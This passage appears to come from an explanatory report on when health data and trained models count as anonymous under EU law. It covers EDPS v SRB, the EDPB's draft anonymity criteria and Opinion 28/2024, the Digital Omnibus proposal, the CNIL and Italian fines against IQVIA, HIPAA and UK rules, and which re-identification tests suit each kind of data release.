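The Court of Justice of the EU's press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), explains that a comment relates to the person who wrote it because an opinion expresses that person's thinking. Pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone, since the codes may effectively prevent outsiders from identifying anyone. But the SRB's duty to tell people where their data would go arose when it collected the data, and it could identify them then. It therefore had to tell them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

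So if the hospital sends its coded table to a university, it has to tell patients about the university, even if the table is anonymous once it arrives there.

Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, reads the ruling as support for the view that whether data is personal depends on who holds it. The campaign group EDRi, in *When data relate to us*, presents it as confirming that data is personal whenever it describes or affects someone, even without a name. EDRi's reading goes too far, because the data must also allow someone to identify the person, and the Court accepted that some holders of coded data cannot do this.

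The EDPB limits how far organisations can use the ruling. A contractor that analyses the table on the hospital's instructions has to treat it as personal data, because the hospital could identify the patients. The university also has to do so if it is reasonably likely to pass the table on to someone who may be able to identify the patients. In an earlier case about a press release, the Court judged identifiability from the position of investigative journalists, since the release was meant for the press. A hospital that publishes its table on the web therefore gains almost nothing from EDPS v SRB, because Ruth's colleague can download it.

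### The draft EU test for anonymity

The EDPB's draft guidelines of 7 July 2026 set three criteria for deciding whether data is legally anonymous. Data that meets all three is anonymous. If it fails one, it may still be anonymous, but the organisation has to investigate further.

- No Record Isolation: no combination of values in the data belongs to only one person. A person's record here means everything in the data known to relate to them, which can be several rows. If Ruth was admitted four times and a code connects the four rows, her record is all four together. Each row could match four other patients' rows and her record could still be unique.
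- No Linkage: nobody can match a record to another record about the same person elsewhere. Answers to an opinion survey will probably meet this if they contain no demographic details, because nobody else has recorded the same thing.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to reach a conclusion about a particular person that could affect their rights or interests and that does not follow from general knowledge.

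The third criterion allows organisations to learn from past data. In one of the draft's examples, a bank uses old loan records to predict that a new applicant will probably not repay. The applicant was never in the records, so the prediction does not count against the records. Another example is the homogeneity attack applied to totals. A manager sees only the totals from a staff survey, knows that the whole team answered, and finds no score above 3, so the manager now knows that every team member is critical of the company.

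To show that an inference does not depend on Ruth's record, the hospital can trace how someone would reach it. If that is impossible, it can compare the release with a version made without her record. If it has deleted the original data, it can only argue that the inference also follows from general knowledge. A hospital that plans to delete its records after a release should therefore run the comparison first.

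Trained models and synthetic tables fall under the same criterion because both store relations between columns instead of the original records. An attacker can give a model some facts about Ruth and use it to infer others. Inferring that she was in the original data can also count, as with the rowing club member.

An attack can count as successful even if it works on only one person. If it works on Ruth but not on the other 999 patients, the whole table is personal data, unless the hospital separates her record from the rest. But the attacker has to know which person it worked on. In the draft's example, an attack does not count if someone infers the salaries of a large staff and gets only one right with real confidence, but cannot tell which.

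The draft sets no numerical threshold for an attacker's confidence. The result only has to be reliable enough for someone to treat the person differently. An employer might do that because of the 9 per cent chance of HIV in the earlier example. A regulator could reasonably conclude that such an attack succeeds, but another could decide that the result is too unreliable.

An organisation can apply the criteria in two ways. The simpler way is to ask whether anyone with the right information could identify somebody, without distinguishing between possible attackers. Data that passes is safe to call anonymous, but some data will fail even though none of its actual recipients could identify anyone. The other way is to list who could get hold of the data and what each of them could do to identify people.

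Under the second approach, the EDPB says organisations should be cautious about assuming that nobody would bother to re-identify people, since motives change and are hard to prove. It treats a contract that forbids re-identification as only a supplement to technical protection. A law that forbids it counts for more, but not against people who will probably break it. For example, a media company might want to share data that can be re-identified only with a file on its own servers. The public authority that receives the data won't steal the file, so the data is anonymous for the authority. Hackers might steal both the data and the file because the company's security is out of date, so the data is not anonymous for them.

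Comments on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, according to the EDPB, which can still change the text before it adopts a final version. Organisations that assessed their data under the 2014 guidance do not have to start again, but the EDPB recommends checking periodically whether new techniques have made re-identification easier.

### When a trained model is anonymous

The EDPB had already considered trained models in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. It rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that anyone will extract their data from the model itself or obtain it, deliberately or by accident, by querying the model.

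A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to prove it, partly by testing the model against known attacks, including membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction of training records. Regulators can also ask how the developer chose the data, whether it limited overfitting or used differential privacy, and how many training records it used per parameter. A readmission model with 30 weights and 1,000 patients has about 33 patients per weight. A neural network with a million weights trained on the same patients has 1,000 weights per patient, so it has far more room to store details of individuals. A developer that cannot document its precautions may be in breach even if nobody has extracted a record.

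Whether a model is anonymous also affects whoever uses it next. Suppose a company unlawfully trains a model on patient records and a hospital buys it. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not cover the hospital's use of the model itself, though it still covers any new patient details that staff enter. If the model is not anonymous, the hospital should have checked how the company trained it.

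The opinion does not set a maximum acceptable success rate for membership attacks. It also came nine months before EDPS v SRB. The 2026 draft allows anonymity to depend on the holder, so a model could in principle be personal data for the hospital that trained it and anonymous for a clinic that can only query it.

### The proposal to redefine personal data

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. Nor would it become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

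The first half is close to EDPS v SRB, but the second would be a large change. At present, a university that is likely to pass the hospital's table to an insurer must consider what the insurer could find out. Under the proposal, the university could treat the table as anonymous until the insurer received it.

Member states rejected the new definition of personal data. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their joint position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that that position keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation. The EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, had warned that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Negotiations between the institutions can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

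Campaigners, unions, academics and companies are still opposing the package. In *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, published by the French human rights league (LDH) on 19 November 2026, they argue that it would weaken fundamental rights and make the law more complex and uncertain. The complaint about complexity and uncertainty is fair for the new definition, because organisations and regulators would have to start again on questions that the Court has only just answered. The member states oppose the definition, so it seems unlikely to survive in its original form.

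### The IQVIA fines

IQVIA analyses health data for drug companies and researchers. In 2026 two regulators fined its subsidiaries over databases of patient records without names. In both cases the company had claimed that the data was anonymous.

CNIL, the French regulator, fined IQVIA €5 million on 26 May. According to CNIL's *Health data* (2026), one database drew on about 14,000 pharmacies and another on several thousand doctors, and together they covered tens of millions of people. Each patient's code stayed the same across entries. The records held year of birth, sex, prescriptions and information about the patient's doctor. Records from doctors could also include marital status, number of children, diagnoses, allergies, weight and sick leave.

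IQVIA relied on EDPS v SRB to argue that the data was anonymous. The CNIL rejected this because of the fixed code, the depth of the data, and the possibility of combining it with public information. It added that, before the ruling, IQVIA had never disputed that the data was personal, and had itself applied for permission to hold it. PPC Land's *CNIL fines IQVIA EUR5M for health data warehouse breaches* reports the regulator's example of an employee who knew a little about a relative and could reconstruct that person's entire treatment history using access the company had legitimately given them. The employee is a "prosecutor", an attacker who knows the target is in the data, so the size of the databases does not protect the relative.

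The CNIL fined IQVIA for breaking the conditions of its permits, not for mislabelling the data. Those conditions applied because the data was personal. IQVIA did not analyse access logs regularly enough to detect abnormal activity. None of the four pharmacies that inspectors visited had told customers that their data went to IQVIA. Pharmacy software also sent data about customers who had refused.

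The Italian fine, of €7 million on 23 September, followed more directly from the label. EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026) describes a database covering about a million patients of 800 family doctors. Again each patient had a fixed code, attached to year of birth, sex, diagnoses, symptoms, prescriptions, examinations, vaccinations and location data. The regulator found that this data could be used to single out patients and potentially re-identify them by reasonable means. It therefore treated the data as personal and found that IQVIA had no proper legal basis, had not told patients enough, had set no suitable time limit for keeping the data, had not assessed the risks and had not secured the database well enough. The database also contained information that directly identified some 3,370 patients.

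IQVIA commissioned an add-on to the doctors' practice software that extracted patient records and sent them to the company, according to *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (Rijo, 2026). The doctors got the software free in return. Because IQVIA paid for the software and wrote its instructions, the regulator held it responsible from the moment the data left each doctor's computer. IQVIA has 120 days to comply if it wants to keep using the database, or it can leave the anonymising to the doctors. It can also challenge the decision in court.

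A million patients among 800 doctors is roughly 1,250 per doctor. If they are spread evenly over two sexes and 90 birth years, each doctor has about seven patients of any given sex and birth year. Someone who knows Ruth's doctor, sex and birth year, and also one of her diagnoses or the month of a vaccination, can often narrow the seven to one. The code then lets them find everything her doctor has recorded about her, not just one entry.

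Replacing the codes every year would limit how much one match reveals, but it would also prevent researchers from following a patient's illness over time, which is a main reason for keeping such a database. It also may not protect patients enough. The EDPB gives the example of an app that splits its users' movements into separate 24-hour tracks. A track that starts in a residential building and stays at one office during the working day still reveals where the person lives and works.

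Neither regulator's announcement gives a probability of re-identification or reports that anyone had traced a patient. Both regulators treated the structure of the data as enough to show that patients could be re-identified. That is consistent with the research on long records, in which four points singled out most phone users, but it leaves organisations unsure how much detail they can keep.

### American, British and genomic rules

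HIPAA gives American hospitals two ways to take data outside its scope. The first is to remove 18 listed kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, record numbers, full-face photographs, all parts of dates except the year, and places smaller than a state. The hospital can keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It must group everyone aged 90 or over together, and it must have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone.

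The second way is to have a qualified expert determine and document that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying an individual is very small. The rule sets no numerical threshold for "very small".

A hospital can easily check its records against the list and know when it has finished, but the list does not include diagnoses. Ruth's row could show her rare heart disease, year of birth and three-digit ZIP code and still pass, unless the hospital knew that someone could recognise her. The rule also lets the hospital attach a code to each record, if it does not derive the code from patient information and keeps the key to itself. A database with fixed codes, like IQVIA's, could therefore pass in the United States if the company made its dates and places less detailed, as the list requires, although two European regulators rejected the same kind of design.

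HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers is almost useless for a trained model, which usually contains none of them, even if it has memorised Ruth's blood results. An expert could consider whether a membership attack shows that a named person is in the data, but the rule does not explicitly require this. HIPAA also covers only healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it would not have protected the app data used against the priest Jeffrey Burrill.

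The British test is closer to the EU's. The ICO asks whether anyone is reasonably likely to identify a person, and accepts that the answer can depend on who holds the data. Its motivated-intruder test can miss what a relative or colleague would find. The Data Protection Act 2018 also makes it a crime to re-identify people knowingly or recklessly without the consent of the organisation that removed their identities. People who test whether the protection works have a defence if they report what they find within 72 hours.

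For genetic data, the NIH has used a ban instead of a test. In 2025 it told researchers with access to its restricted genomic data not to share generative models trained on it, because such models can reveal their training data. The ban removes the need to measure how much a model leaks, but it also blocks the sharing of models that leak nothing. The NIH had a similar concern in 2008, when it withdrew average genetic data after Homer's attack.

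### Which tests fit which release

A hospital in the EU has to show that identification is very unlikely for every patient, so a good average or a test on only some patients proves little. If five of 1,000 patients are exposed and the hospital runs its test attacks on the records of a random 300, the chance of missing all five is about 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent. At least the fast tests should therefore cover every patient.

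| Release | Tests to run | What the hospital also has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Table of real rows | Size of each patient's class, counting all their rows together; share of each class with the same diagnosis; an attempt to match rows to named people | Whether anyone could know who is in the table |
| Synthetic table | Membership and attribute attacks on several tables from the same generator, compared with patients it never saw | Whether any column still holds real values |
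| Model behind a query interface | Membership and attribute attacks using only the answers the server gives | Who could get the model file |
| Published model | The strongest attacks available, using the file | Whether the file contains training records, and what formal limit it has |

For a table released to the public, the hospital should use 1/k rather than 1/K, since somebody nearly always knows that Ruth was a patient. Someone should also attempt the matching with current tools, because the EDPB expects AI agents to make attacks faster and cheaper, and Lermen's web-searching model has already done so.

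For a synthetic table, the hospital should hold back a random group of patients before fitting the generator, and should not rely on distance to the closest record alone. If some columns still contain real data, it also has to run the tests for a real table.

If outsiders can use a model only through an interface, test attacks should face the same restrictions they do, including the query limit and rounded probabilities. A test without these restrictions would exaggerate the risk from outsiders. But staff and successful hackers could get the model file, so the hospital also needs to know how well the model withstands attacks without the restrictions.

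A readmission model is small enough for the hospital to run the likelihood-ratio attack on every patient. The attack compares how the model behaves when trained with and without each record, which is close to what the EDPB asks for. The attack's shadow models are trained on half as many patients as the real model, so the test will probably overstate the leak slightly, which is safer than understating it.

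The same attacks work on a published model, and attackers can query it without limit. The hospital should also rule out types of model whose files contain training records. If it used differential privacy, it should report ε per patient alongside the attack results.

If a stronger attack appears next year, the hospital can switch off a server that hosts its model, but it cannot recall copies of a published model file or of a table on the web. For a published model, a formal limit is therefore worth more than another test in which an attack fails.
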